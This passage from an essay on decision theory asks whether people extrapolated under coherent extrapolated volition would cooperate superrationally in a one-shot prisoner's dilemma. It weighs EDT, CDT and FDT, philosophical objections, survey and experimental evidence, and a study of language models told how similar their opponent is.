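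To separate the other player's similarity to you from their general tendency to cooperate, suppose they mirror your choice with probability *s* and otherwise cooperate with probability *r*, whatever you do. *What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?* derives the condition under which a player who follows EDT cooperates in this case.

When the other player mirrors you, cooperating gets you 3 instead of 1, a gain of 2. When the other player doesn't, you are back in the dominance argument, where cooperating costs you 1 + *r* on average. Cooperating is therefore better when 2*s* is greater than (1 − *s*)(1 + *r*). Rearranging gives

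*s* > (1 + *r*)/(3 + *r*).

| Chance that a player who isn't mirroring you cooperates (*r*) | Chance of mirroring needed (*s*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | more than 1/3 |
| 0.3 | more than about 0.39 |
| 0.5 | more than 3/7, or about 0.43 |
| 1 | more than 1/2 |

The value 0.3 is the rate at which Hofstadter's twenty friends cooperated. If players who weren't mirroring you cooperated that often, you would need about a 39 percent chance of mirroring. At the middle value, 0.5, the two thresholds correspond, because a player who mirrors you with probability 3/7 and otherwise tosses a fair coin matches you with probability 3/7 + 2/7 = 5/7.

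You need more mirroring when the other player is generally more cooperative, because you gain 2 by defecting against a cooperator but only 1 by defecting against a defector. If the lone defector got 4 instead of 5, defecting would add 1 in both cases, and the threshold would be 1/3 whatever the value of *r*.

EDT players accept both calculations, because *q* and *s* describe what they should expect of the other player given their own move. FDT players accept them only if the players' moves match because of a shared procedure. For them, *s* would be the probability that both choices depend on the same procedure.

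CDT players accept the arithmetic in the first calculation but reject its probabilities. It gives the other player a probability *q* of cooperating if you cooperate and 1 − *q* if you defect. Since your move doesn't cause theirs, a CDT player uses the same probability in both cases, as in the dominance argument, and so defects however similar the players are.

### Why FDT players are not simply kind

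Suppose the other player is a rock with "cooperate" written on it. The rock will do the same thing whatever you do, and you get 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so FDT recommends defecting, as do CDT and EDT. FDT also recommends defecting against a saintly person who cooperates with everybody, even defectors. You would get 5 and the saint would get nothing. An FDT player cooperates only when the other player's choice depends, in the relevant way, on the FDT player's.

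The right move against the rock can depend on who else you might have met. Suppose that a tenth of the players you could meet are such rocks, and the rest cooperate only with players who would cooperate both with them and with a rock. If you would cooperate with everyone, you always get 3. If you would defect against rocks, you get 5 a tenth of the time and at most 1 otherwise, so you average at most 1.4. An FDT player would therefore cooperate with the rock, but only to gain the cooperation of the others.

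Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about voting. Ten people can each spend $1,000 to vote, and each gets $1 million if all ten do. If they all know that everyone follows CDT, each votes only if they already expect the other nine to. FDT players vote because they recognize that the others are reasoning the same way, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that altruism is not the reason.

If extrapolated people followed FDT, they might therefore exploit anyone among them who cooperated unconditionally.

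### Correlation without a shared procedure

EDT and FDT agree about exact copies but can disagree about players who are similar in other ways. Suppose a gene makes people more likely to cooperate, and you are playing against a relative who probably shares it. Your cooperating may be evidence that you both have the gene, which would make your relative more likely to cooperate too. An EDT player can treat this as a reason to cooperate, but an FDT player can do so only if the gene gives you both the same way of deciding.

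Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a well-known problem with this structure. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. You would enjoy smoking. By a simple application of EDT, you should not smoke, because smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion. CDT and FDT both recommend smoking, since your decision doesn't affect whether you have the lesion.

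EDT's defenders reply that if you already know how much you want to smoke, smoking tells you nothing more about the lesion. Schwarz adds that the philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price have argued that such medical cases would have to be very unusual to cause trouble for EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the smoking problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

They prefer a case of blackmail that self-knowledge doesn't resolve. You have heard a rumor that termites have done $1 million of damage to your house. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and writes you a letter asking for $1,000. She explains that she sent it only because either the house is sound and you will pay, or it has termites and you won't.

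Once you have this letter, paying would be good news, because it would mean that you have no termites, so an EDT player pays. But paying has no effect on the termites. If you are someone who pays, you lose $1,000 whenever the house is sound and save nothing when it isn't, so CDT and FDT players refuse.

This counts against treating every correlation as a reason to act. It also means that premise 3 is easier to satisfy if extrapolated people follow EDT, because any strong enough correlation between their choices satisfies it. If they follow FDT, the correlation has to come from their decision procedures.

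### Objections to FDT

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher Will MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign where ours doesn't and omits it where ours does. Nothing inside the calculator determines whether it computes a different function, or computes the same function for people who use the minus sign in the opposite way.

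Abram Demski, who defends FDT, accepts in comments on MacAskill's essay that this is a serious challenge. He thinks other questions, such as whether an organism is suffering, also depend on facts about which computation a physical system is running. That is a reason to look for an account of when two systems are running the same computation, but it doesn't provide one.

MacAskill also points out that a predictor can be reliable without running anything like your procedure. For example, it might only ask where you are from, because Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two. FDT then seems to recommend taking both boxes, though people who take one still get richer. Demski is willing to accept that result in some cases, but suggests that in others there could be partial dependence. If a tenth of Scots choose as they do because they read the same fairy tale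 as you, supposing that you chose differently might mean supposing that they did too.

Players who are almost alike are the hardest case in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) considers playing against a twin who is similar but not identical to you. You can sensibly ask how likely the twin is to cooperate, given that you do. But if you set aside this statistical link between your choices, it is much less clear what the twin's decision procedure would have produced if yours had produced something else.

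The objection matters for premise 3, because extrapolated people would presumably still differ. An EDT player could in principle estimate *q* from how often similar people choose alike. An FDT player would also have to know how much of that agreement came from a shared procedure, and there is no accepted way to measure that.

FDT also requires you to imagine that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have. If your procedure leads to cooperation, it could not lead to defection from the same input, just as 6,288 and 1,048 could not add up to anything but 7,336. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, *The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020), which presents FDT, treats all implementations of one function as giving identical results even when you imagine a different output. This settles what exact copies of you would do, but not what else would be different.

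Schwarz argues that we have no good model of how to suppose something impossible. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT players did the same, they could conclude that if they took both boxes, the opaque box would be empty, and also that it would contain a million. He also asks whether someone who supposes that FDT gives a different answer to this problem may assume that it still gives the same answers to all others.

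Yudkowsky and Soares agree that they have no satisfactory theory here, and they call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They reply that mathematicians can reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproven conjecture were false, even though it may turn out to be true. But those mathematicians don't yet know which supposition is impossible, and they can no longer suppose it once someone finds a proof. Demski also calls the difficulty grave, but he thinks every decision theory will eventually face it. He argues that if the laws of physics are mathematical, imagining a different physical act also means imagining that some mathematics came out differently.

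**Choosing a certain loss.** MacAskill's best-known objection is a case he calls Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and you will slowly burn to death if you take it. The right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago simulated you, and she put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying she had predicted you would take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect your reputation or anyone's future predictions.

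According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking the left box. If your procedure output "left", the simulation would almost certainly have output "left" too, so there would have been no bomb and you would have saved $100. But you can see the bomb, and MacAskill thinks that when you know exactly what each act will bring you, you should take the better one. CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100.

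Demski answers that you should judge a way of choosing by how well you would expect it to do before seeing the boxes. By that standard, taking the left box saves $100 in all but one case in a trillion trillion. He compares someone who objects after seeing the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds, lost, and now calls it a bad bet. This is a good reason to want to be a person who takes the left box, but a weaker reason to take it once you have seen the bomb, because unlike the gambler, you can still avoid the bomb by paying $100 for the right box.

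*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) tries to avoid this disagreement. The post suggests that FDT's defenders have really been studying which choices are good to commit to in advance. One could then accept that choosing to burn to death is irrational in the ordinary sense, and still think that someone who had committed to it should go through with it.

The post also separates two questions that FDT combines. The first is whether you should act as you would have committed to act before making your observations. The second is what you should imagine changing when you imagine choosing differently. Bomb is a problem for FDT's answer to the first question. In the one-shot dilemma, neither player sees the other's move before choosing, so you could pay the $100 in Bomb and still cooperate with your copy, as an EDT player does. Premise 2 therefore doesn't require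 extrapolated people to accept FDT's advice about the bomb.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly from its results. Two players who are exact copies get 3 each if they follow FDT and 1 each if they follow CDT. They say it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were one you would hide from people you love because it would make them worse off.

Schwarz agrees that people who cooperate in this situation do better than people who defect, but he doesn't think this shows which choice is rational. He also describes a case in which FDT players seem to do worse. In his example, you are deciding whether to have a child, which you know would make your life miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, you might not exist, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having the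 child, and you end up with a worse life than a CDT player would.

Anyone can invent a situation that punishes the followers of a particular theory, as a commenter on the Bulldog's post points out in FDT's defense. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim that FDT does best only in "fair" problems, where the result depends on what you do in that problem and not on which theory you use to decide. They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Schwarz says a causal decision theorist can call even Newcomb's problem unfair, because the result also depends on what is already in the box, which you don't control. One could also call the prisoner's dilemma with your copy unfair, because you don't control the copy's choice.

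MacAskill suggests that the two sides are judging different things. He says CDT can be used to evaluate kinds of people as well as single acts. Defecting might be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, even though it is better to be someone who cooperates. He says it might be better, for example, because you will face more dilemmas later or because other people can tell what you are like. These reasons don't apply when strangers who can't observe each other play only once, so MacAskill's version of CDT then gives a selfish player no reason to be a cooperator.

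Schwarz says that neither he nor FDT's defenders can prove their judgments right from neutral premises. In the game against an exact copy, both sides of this dispute know the payoffs, and they know that the players will choose alike and that neither player's choice causes the other's. They still disagree about what to do, so giving extrapolated people more facts about the game would not settle which theory they should follow.

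## Whether knowing more and reflecting longer would change how people decide

Besides learning facts about a particular game, people in Yudkowsky's extrapolation would think for longer, learn more philosophy, pick up new skills and lose some motives they dislike. Premise 1 is that this would change how they reason about choices. Premise 2 is that they would end up reasoning superrationally, or by something like FDT. Whether either premise is true depends partly on what kind of thing a person's decision theory is.

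### A fact, a skill or a commitment

Perhaps there is a correct decision theory, and which one is correct is a fact like the location of Fred's diamond. The condition that we "knew more" would then cover it. If Fred reasons by the wrong theory, his extrapolated self would have learned the right one, and the AI could treat his error like his wrong guess about the boxes. That supports premise 1 for everyone who is now mistaken, but not premise 2, because if the correct theory is CDT, extrapolation would turn people who now cooperate with their twins into defectors.

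There may be no fact about which decision theory is correct. The blog post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* takes this view, while allowing that people can still argue about which theory is best. If the view is right, learning every fact would not settle how Fred decides. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) suggest in *Winning isn't enough* that even without such facts, people can reflect on which principles they find most compelling, as they do in ethics, but two well-informed people might find different principles compelling.

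If deciding is a skill, the relevant condition is that we "thought faster", which for Yudkowsky includes giving our existing ways of thinking more computing power. Someone who reasons causally and compares 3*p* with 1 + 4*p* would calculate faster and estimate *p* better. Neither improvement would change the choice, because defecting has the higher expected payoff for every value of *p*. Yudkowsky also says that Fred would have to acquire new skills before he could specify a friendly AI, and noticing when someone else is running your decision procedure might be one of them. But causal decision theorists can notice this too and still defect.

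People may also regard their way of deciding as part of who they are, much as some people keep promises that have become hard to keep. Two phrases from the definition of CEV then apply, "more the people we wished we were" and "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Yudkowsky uses the second to mean that your volition should include only the parts of your personality that you would want it to include. One causal reasoner may be proud of resisting wishful thinking and want to stay that way. Another may resemble Sidney Nagel, who defected in Hofstadter's game but wished he could justify cooperating. Both defect today, but extrapolation might preserve the first one's reasoning and change the second one's. Premise 1 would then be true of some people and false of others, and CEV would find no decision theory on which humanity agreed.

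### Being persuaded by the one-boxers' money

Some causal reasoners do change their minds. Wolfgang Spohn developed his own version of causal decision theory in 1976 and was by his own account an ardent two-boxer for many years. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he argues that causal decision theorists should take one box.

He had been bothered by an old taunt: if you're so smart, "why ain'cha rich?" Lewis used the question as the title of a 1981 paper. People who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that a rational person can do nothing about it. The philosopher James Joyce gives this reply to a character named Rachel, who took both boxes and is questioned by Irene, who took one. Rachel grants that Irene is richer. But the million was in Irene's box before Irene chose, and it was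 never in Rachel's, so Rachel would only have lost $1,000 by choosing as Irene did. Two causal reasoners who get 1 each in the prisoner's dilemma can say the same about a pair of cooperators who get 3 each.

*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a LessWrong post, quotes a defender of one-boxing who says instead that Rachel envies Irene only for her choice, because the predictor didn't care what reasoning led to it. Both descriptions fit the facts, but they differ on whether Rachel could have had Irene's million, which was the original dispute.

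Spohn accepted the causal reply until it began to sound self-pitying to him. He then looked for a way to take one box without giving up CDT, and he found it in a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. In the puzzle, a scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. At noon you will have no reason to drink the toxin, so it seems you can't honestly intend to drink it.

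Spohn replies that making up your mind is itself an event with effects. If you decide before midnight and refuse to reopen the question, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. By ordinary causal standards this is a good decision, since $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness. Similarly, he says that in Newcomb's problem you may have been committed to taking one box all along, and this commitment caused both the prediction and your choice. On his account, when you deliberate in front of the boxes, you only discover what you had already decided. He concedes that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account.

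The argument works only if your decision influences the predictor. When two strangers play a one-shot dilemma and can't observe each other, neither player's decision affects the other's. A causal reasoner could therefore accept the whole argument and still defect.

The case is better evidence for premise 1 than for premise 2. A specialist who knew all the arguments changed his mind, but it took him more than two decades. Spohn adds that Richard Jeffrey, whose work gave rise to EDT, changed his mind about Newcomb's problem several times. An extrapolation that gave people one more year of thought would probably have missed the specialist's change of mind, and its result for Jeffrey would have depended on when it stopped.

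Clifton and DiGiovanni doubt that good results can settle which theory to hold. They consider several things "winning" might mean. One is avoiding any series of choices that is certain to leave you worse off than another, but many ways of deciding pass that test. Another is using whatever has worked before, but past success is a guide only if you have some idea why it happened and whether the same causes are still present. That belief needs support from something other than past success.

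The same point applies to extrapolated people. Suppose they watched a million dilemmas between exact copies and saw cooperators average 3 and defectors average 1. Causal reasoners among them would have predicted this result, so experience alone, however long, would give them no reason to change how they decide. To change, they would have to start judging choices by a different principle.

### Choosing a disposition because it pays

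A selfish person who isn't persuaded might still want to become a cooperator. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier contrasted two kinds of people. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever is best for herself at the time. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. The philosopher Stephen Darwall explains that Gauthier thought straightforward maximizers do worse by their own standard, because others won't make agreements with someone who will break them whenever she benefits from doing so.

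In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh sets out the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the cooperative disposition, because it gets you the most from dealings with people who share it. Second, once you have acquired it, it is rational to act on it.

How much the disposition pays depends on how well people can read one another. Gauthier's model for this can be worked out with the standard payoffs. Let *f* be the fraction of people you meet who are constrained maximizers. When two constrained maximizers meet, they recognize each other with probability *m* and get 3 each. Otherwise, they both defect and get 1. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, she mistakes him for a cooperator with probability *e*, so that she gets 0 and he gets 5. Otherwise, they both get 1. On average,

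- a constrained maximizer gets 1 + 2*fm* − (1 − *f*)*e*, and
- a straightforward maximizer gets 1 + 4*fe*.

The constrained maximizer does better when

*m*/*e* > 3/2 + 1/(2*f*).

| Constrained maximizers in the population (*f*) | How many times likelier recognition must be than exploitation (*m*/*e*) |
|---|---|
| 10% | more than 6.5 |
| 50% | more than 2.5 |
| 90% | more than about 2.06 |

Even if nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer, the disposition benefits them only if each is at least twice as likely to recognize a fellow cooperator as to be fooled by a cheat. If people couldn't read one another at all, these two probabilities, *m* and *e*, would be equal and the disposition would never benefit them. Gauthier's argument therefore gives a selfish person no reason to become a cooperator for the sake of games against strangers who know nothing about her.

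Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves the model by allowing for accidental exploitation, but still finds the argument defective. He thinks it arguably covers only a single rational actor who joins a population that follows simple rules. The formula above has the same limitation because it holds *f* fixed while you choose a disposition. If everyone else is choosing one too, *f* depends on their choices.

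Derek Parfit argued against the second step. One example in his *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) is a person who ignores threats. Becoming such a person, and being seen to be one, may benefit you because people then have no reason to threaten you. But if someone threatens you anyway and will carry out the threat, ignoring it would be disastrous. Parfit thinks it would also be irrational, however sensible it was to acquire the disposition. Similarly, he argues that temporary insanity can be worth having in some situations without making the things you do while insane rational.

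Parfit is persuasive about what is rational, and by 1993 Gauthier had given up several key points of his theory, although he kept trying to derive cooperation from rationality alone. But premise 2 is a prediction about how extrapolated people would reason. If they made themselves into constrained maximizers and could recognize one another, they would cooperate, even if Parfit is right that each cooperative act is a mistake. They still wouldn't be superrational, because their cooperation would depend on what they could see of each other's character. A superrational player needs to know only that the other player reasons the same way.

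### Rewriting yourself before the copies exist

People can change their dispositions only slowly and in part. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers an ideal agent that follows causal decision theory and can rewrite its own decision procedure at will. Someone is about to copy the agent and have it play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against the copy.

With the standard payoffs, an agent that doesn't rewrite itself before being copied will get 1, because both it and the copy will defect. If it first rewrites itself to cooperate, the copy will inherit the change and each will get 3. CDT recommends this, because the rewrite causes the copy to cooperate. But if the agent can rewrite itself only after the copying, CDT recommends against it, even though the agent's goals are the same, because changing one agent no longer changes the other.

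In Oesterheld's version with people, a perfectly trustworthy being called Omega announces that it will copy you tonight, and that you and your copies will play for high stakes tomorrow. It leaves you a book on how to commit yourself to any action by self-hypnosis. A selfish causal reasoner should read the book this evening, because tomorrow will be too late.

A causal agent that expected many such problems could make one general change to itself instead of many small ones. From then on, it would do whatever it would have committed itself to at the moment of the change. The resulting agent is known as "Son of CDT". According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor examined it after the change, but takes both if the predictor examined the original agent and worked out what it would become.

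Soares and Fallenstein show that this can be expensive. A researcher has a copy of a rich agent's original code and a virus that would cost each of them $150 million. Once released, the virus can be stopped only if the agent pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher is risk-averse and will release the virus only if confident that the agent would pay. The agent knows all this and can rewrite itself before the researcher decides. It would do best to be the kind of agent that rewrites itself to refuse, because the researcher would then predict the refusal and not release the virus. But the researcher predicts from the copy of the original code, which the agent can't change. Reasoning causally, the agent sees nothing to gain from rewriting itself, so it doesn't, and it pays after the virus is released.

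They conclude that causal agents would not arrive at a satisfactory decision theory by improving themselves, and they say EDT is unstable for similar reasons. This is a difficulty for premise 2, because it means a person could reflect on how they decide, fix every fault they could see, and still not become an FDT player.

Extrapolated people would mostly be in the position of the agent that waited too long, because their similarities come from belonging to one species, speaking related languages or having had similar teachers, all of which predate the extrapolation. A causal reasoner who considered becoming an FDT player would notice that switching wouldn't affect any stranger who couldn't see it. If switching led her to cooperate with such a stranger, she would expect to lose 1 + *p*.

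She would gain only if other people responded to the change. The condition that we "had grown up farther together" might provide for this. Her friends might see that she had become trustworthy and start cooperating with her, or they might follow her example. That would give her a reason to be trustworthy toward people who can observe her, which is roughly what Gauthier recommended. She would need some other reason to cooperate with a stranger who merely thinks the way she does.

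### Whether idealization has a single endpoint

Son of CDT also raises a difficulty for the idea that long reflection would lead people to decide in the same way. FDT's defenders say that the theory recommends its own use, so someone who starts with it has no reason to switch. Someone who starts with CDT would switch once, to son of CDT, and would then have no reason to switch again, even though they would still defect against strangers. Which theory people ended up with would depend on which they started with, unless an argument changed someone's mind.

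Philosophers have long had similar doubts about ideal versions of people. According to one family of theories, what is good for you is what you would want for yourself if you were fully informed. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no one could be informed in the way these theories require. To compare possible lives fairly, you would have to know what each is like from the inside. But part of the experience of living in a closed religious community may be not knowing the alternatives, and someone who has sampled every other life can't have that experience. Connie Rosati added in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that how we take in information depends on our character, so there may be no single point of view from which one person could appreciate everything. A person changed enough to do so might be so unlike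 you that you would have no reason to accept her advice.

Whether to cooperate in a small game is easier to think about than how to live, and you can follow the dominance argument without experiencing many different lives. But Rosati's worry about authority still applies. If you defect today, and your extrapolated self cooperates after fifty years of philosophy that you can't follow, you may reasonably ask why that self's way of deciding should count as yours.

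David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks the more basic question of why ideal conditions should matter. We trust an observer with good eyesight and good light because these help people see what is there, which doesn't depend on the observer. If your good consists in what your ideal self would want, there is no independent fact to track, and it becomes hard to justify idealizing. Enoch's question affects the three views of decision theory differently. If the correct theory is a fact, more reflection is useful because it helps you find that fact. If your theory is a commitment, a defender of CEV needs a different reason to prefer the commitments you would have after reflection to the ones you have now. The best available reason may be that you want to be guided by reflection, though not everyone does.

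Joe Carlsmith points out in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) that there are many ways to idealize a person, and these may lead to different results. Someone has to choose how long the ideal self thinks, what it reads and whom it talks to. Asking the ideal self which procedure is best doesn't help, because one must first choose a procedure to produce that self. Carlsmith thinks people may sometimes have to decide what to value instead of finding out what an ideal version of them values.

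The order in which someone hears the arguments might change what he decides. Suppose one Fred hears the dominance argument first and finds it so clear that he treats the case of the exact copy as a trick. Another Fred learns the same arguments but hears about the copy first, so he treats the dominance argument as the trick. Critics of CEV have long objected that extrapolation could go in very different directions for reasons as slight as this, or because of Fred's mood that day. Yudkowsky similarly says that different possible futures of the hunter-gatherer Fred would probably write different AIs.

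Defenders can reply that the extrapolated Freds would know about this effect. Most people don't want their views to depend on the order in which they heard the arguments, so they would keep thinking until the order stopped mattering. This is a good answer if there is only one stable view. But learning a distinction can create a new choice. Someone who has always loved "heat" in food may learn that temperature and spiciness are different things, and could then value either, both or neither. Most people who say they want to choose the act with the best results have never had to distinguish the results it causes from the results it indicates. Once they learn the difference, their earlier wish may not specify which they meant.

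Yudkowsky wants the AI to keep options open where extrapolation gives no clear answer. That would happen here if some of a person's extrapolated selves used causal reasoning and others used functional reasoning. Premise 2 would then fail, even though nobody had shown that extrapolated people would defect.

### Evidence from people who have thought about it

Professional philosophers have probably reflected the most on these problems. David Bourget and David Chalmers asked them about Newcomb's problem in the first PhilPapers survey, in 2009. Oesterheld reports that about 30 percent favored taking both boxes and about 20 percent favored one. Many of the rest were undecided or didn't know the problem well enough to answer. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both boxes. In the 2020 survey, which had a wider sample, 39 percent of philosophers favored two boxes and 31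 percent favored one.

The specialists' answers count against premise 2. They know the arguments best, and they lean toward the theory that recommends defecting against a twin. But they chose their specialty, and many of them learned it from teachers who already accepted CDT, so the survey doesn't show whether studying the problem changed anyone's mind. The survey question was also about Newcomb's problem, not the prisoner's dilemma against a twin. Oesterheld notes that some writers think the evidential intuition is stronger in problems of cooperation, so some philosophers who would take both boxes might still cooperate with a copy.

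An experiment, unlike a survey, can give people an argument and test whether they change their answers. Keith Stanovich and Richard West did this in *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making and the Understanding/Acceptance Principle* (1999). They drew on Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's idea that the better people understand a sound principle, the more they will follow it. They examined whether people with higher cognitive ability or a greater tendency to reflect were more likely to give the textbook answers to standard reasoning problems. They also showed people arguments for and against those answers, then asked them to choose again. Limited understanding could explain why people departed from the textbook answers on several problems, but not on others, especially some about how to use background statistics.

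Stanovich and West have suggested that when experts disagree, shifts in people's answers after they read arguments for each side can be evidence about which answer is right. The method suits the dispute over cooperation, since one could show people both the dominance argument and the argument from similarity. But reading a short argument involves little reflection. A shift would show which argument people found more convincing at first reading, and they might change their minds after more thought, as Buresh did partway through his own reasoning in Hofstadter's game.

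Psychologists have also varied how long people think. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (2012), David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak had groups of four play a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player received some money and could contribute any part of it to a common pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among the four. Every dollar contributed returned only 50 cents to the contributor, but the group earned the most if everyone gave everything. The experimenters told some players to decide within ten seconds and others to wait at least ten seconds. The hurried players contributed more. Rand and his colleagues proposed that people learn in daily life that cooperating benefits them, cooperate out of habit, and become more selfish when they reflect.

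If that were right, it would be bad news for premise 2, because it would suggest that reflection leads people away from cooperation. But other researchers had trouble repeating the result. In 2017, Samantha Bouwmeester, Peter Verkoeijen and colleagues combined the results of 21 laboratories that had all followed one plan agreed in advance. About 66 percent of the players whom they told to hurry failed to answer in time. The result depended on what the researchers did with these people:

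| Players included | Extra contribution under time pressure, original study | Extra contribution under time pressure, 21 laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Only those who kept to the time limits | 15.31 percentage points | 10.37 percentage points |
| Everyone | 8.6 percentage points | −0.37 percentage points |

The bottom row is the fairer test because it includes everyone who was randomly assigned to hurry, even those who were too slow. If people who find the game confusing are both slower and less generous, leaving them out of the hurried group makes hurrying appear to increase generosity even when it has no effect.

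*The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited*, by Amanda Kvarven, Eirik Strømland and colleagues (2020), analyzed 82 experiments with 29,315 participants. To make people decide more intuitively, the experiments rushed them, distracted them with another task, tired them out first, or told them to rely on their feelings. Overall, intuition increased cooperation slightly, but without six experiments that told people to rely on emotion over reason, there was no clear effect.

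These results remove some evidence against premise 2 but don't support it. In the time-pressure studies, "reflection" meant waiting more than ten seconds. Participants learned no decision theory and had no reason to think that the other players were especially similar to them. Someone could think about such a game for an hour and never consider superrationality, just as most of Hofstadter's friends didn't.

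### Language models told how similar their opponent is

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) did tell the players how similar they were. Nine language models played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and each received a score for its similarity to the other player, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. The study collected ten answers at each step. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, all the models except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time.

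Six of the nine models always defected at a score of 0 percent, reached full cooperation at a score between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80 percent, where it did so 70 percent of the time, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every score, and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose.

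The models' written reasoning included both sides of the philosophers' dispute. Some treated the other player as independent even at 100 percent similarity, and defected by dominance. Others treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same move, and calculated expected payoffs. Kundu and colleagues found that these models usually assumed that a player who didn't match them would defect, though a few assumed it would do the opposite of what they did. With the standard payoffs, cooperating is better above a score of 1/3 under the first assumption, but only above 5/7 under the second. Two models that both treated the score as a probability could therefore play differently at 50 percent.

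This reasoning rarely included appeals to the common good, while superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 percent of answers. But some of the cooperation depended little on a reasoned estimate of similarity. Three models cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. In a later experiment, the Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that were random noise.

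Kundu and colleagues also mention earlier findings that more capable language models tend to have more favorable attitudes toward EDT. Taken alone, that would suggest better reasoners move toward cooperation, the opposite of what the survey of decision theorists suggests. But language models learn from human writing, which includes Hofstadter's argument and decades of discussion about it. A more capable model may have found the stronger argument, or it may only be better at recognizing the problem and repeating what writers on the subject tend to recommend.

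## How similar and how visible to one another extrapolated people would be

Even if extrapolated people reasoned superrationally or by FDT, they would cooperate only if premise 3 also held. That premise requires them to be similar enough to one another or able to see how the others decide.

### Sharing values, a way of deciding, or choices

Two people can have the same values, use the same decision procedure or make correlated choices. Any one of these can occur without the others.

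Hofstadter's twenty friends included a married couple, Dorothy and Peter Denning. In the game, each aimed to win as much money as possible, but she defected and he cooperated. If they had cared only about their joint winnings, they would have had no dilemma between them, because together they would get 6 if both cooperated, 5 if only one did and 2 if neither did.

People can also decide alike while wanting different things. Oesterheld imagines two people in distant parts of the universe. One cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. The other cares only about art and other interesting things and lives where both these and suffering are abundant. Each could do much more for the other's goal than for their own. If they reason alike, each can treat their own decision to help as a sign that the other will help too. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large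 worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives a mathematical model of this kind of cooperation. In the model, players who are certain that everyone shares their values have nothing to trade.

A shared procedure doesn't guarantee correlated choices. In another of Oesterheld's examples, twenty people who think alike can each add $2 to everyone else's winnings or take $5 for themselves. You have written C, for cooperate, on your postcard when a postal worker, who has predicted replies to such games for years and is almost never wrong, tells you that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. Your choice now gives you no further evidence about theirs, so if you follow EDT, you change your answer and take the $5. The others heard similar predictions and did the same. Oesterheld concludes that "lack of knowledge is evidential power", meaning that you can treat your own choice as evidence about other people's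 only while you lack better evidence.

Finally, choices can be correlated even when two people share neither values nor decision procedures. Suppose two strangers read a newspaper column about the dilemma. One checks the columnist's argument and finds it sound, and the other never follows arguments but does whatever this columnist advises. Someone who hadn't seen the column could infer either player's likely move from the other's.

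### What the extrapolation would do to each kind of likeness

If people "knew more", their beliefs would converge, and so would any values that differ only because someone is mistaken. Knowing more might also destroy the correlation between their choices. In Arbital's version, extrapolated people know everything the AI knows. If that includes the AI's predictions of how everyone will play, they are all in the position of the player at the post office, and those who follow EDT will defect. Oesterheld's remedy is to commit to cooperating before hearing any prediction. FDT players act as if they had made such commitments, so they could still cooperate.

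If we "thought faster", people would follow arguments they now fail to follow. They would then make decisions in more similar ways if one argument convinced everyone, but their vague disagreements about how to decide could also become firm.

Becoming "more the people we wished we were" could make people less alike. Someone who admires loyalty and someone who admires hard-headedness would move toward different ideals. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, a blog post that is fairly hopeful about what even ruthless people would want on reflection, acknowledges that humans may diverge radically as they reflect and change themselves.

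The best support for premise 3 is the condition that we "had grown up farther together". People who influenced one another for long enough might come to share values and ways of deciding, and they would learn a lot about each other. But they might also settle into several communities and be similar only to others in their own.

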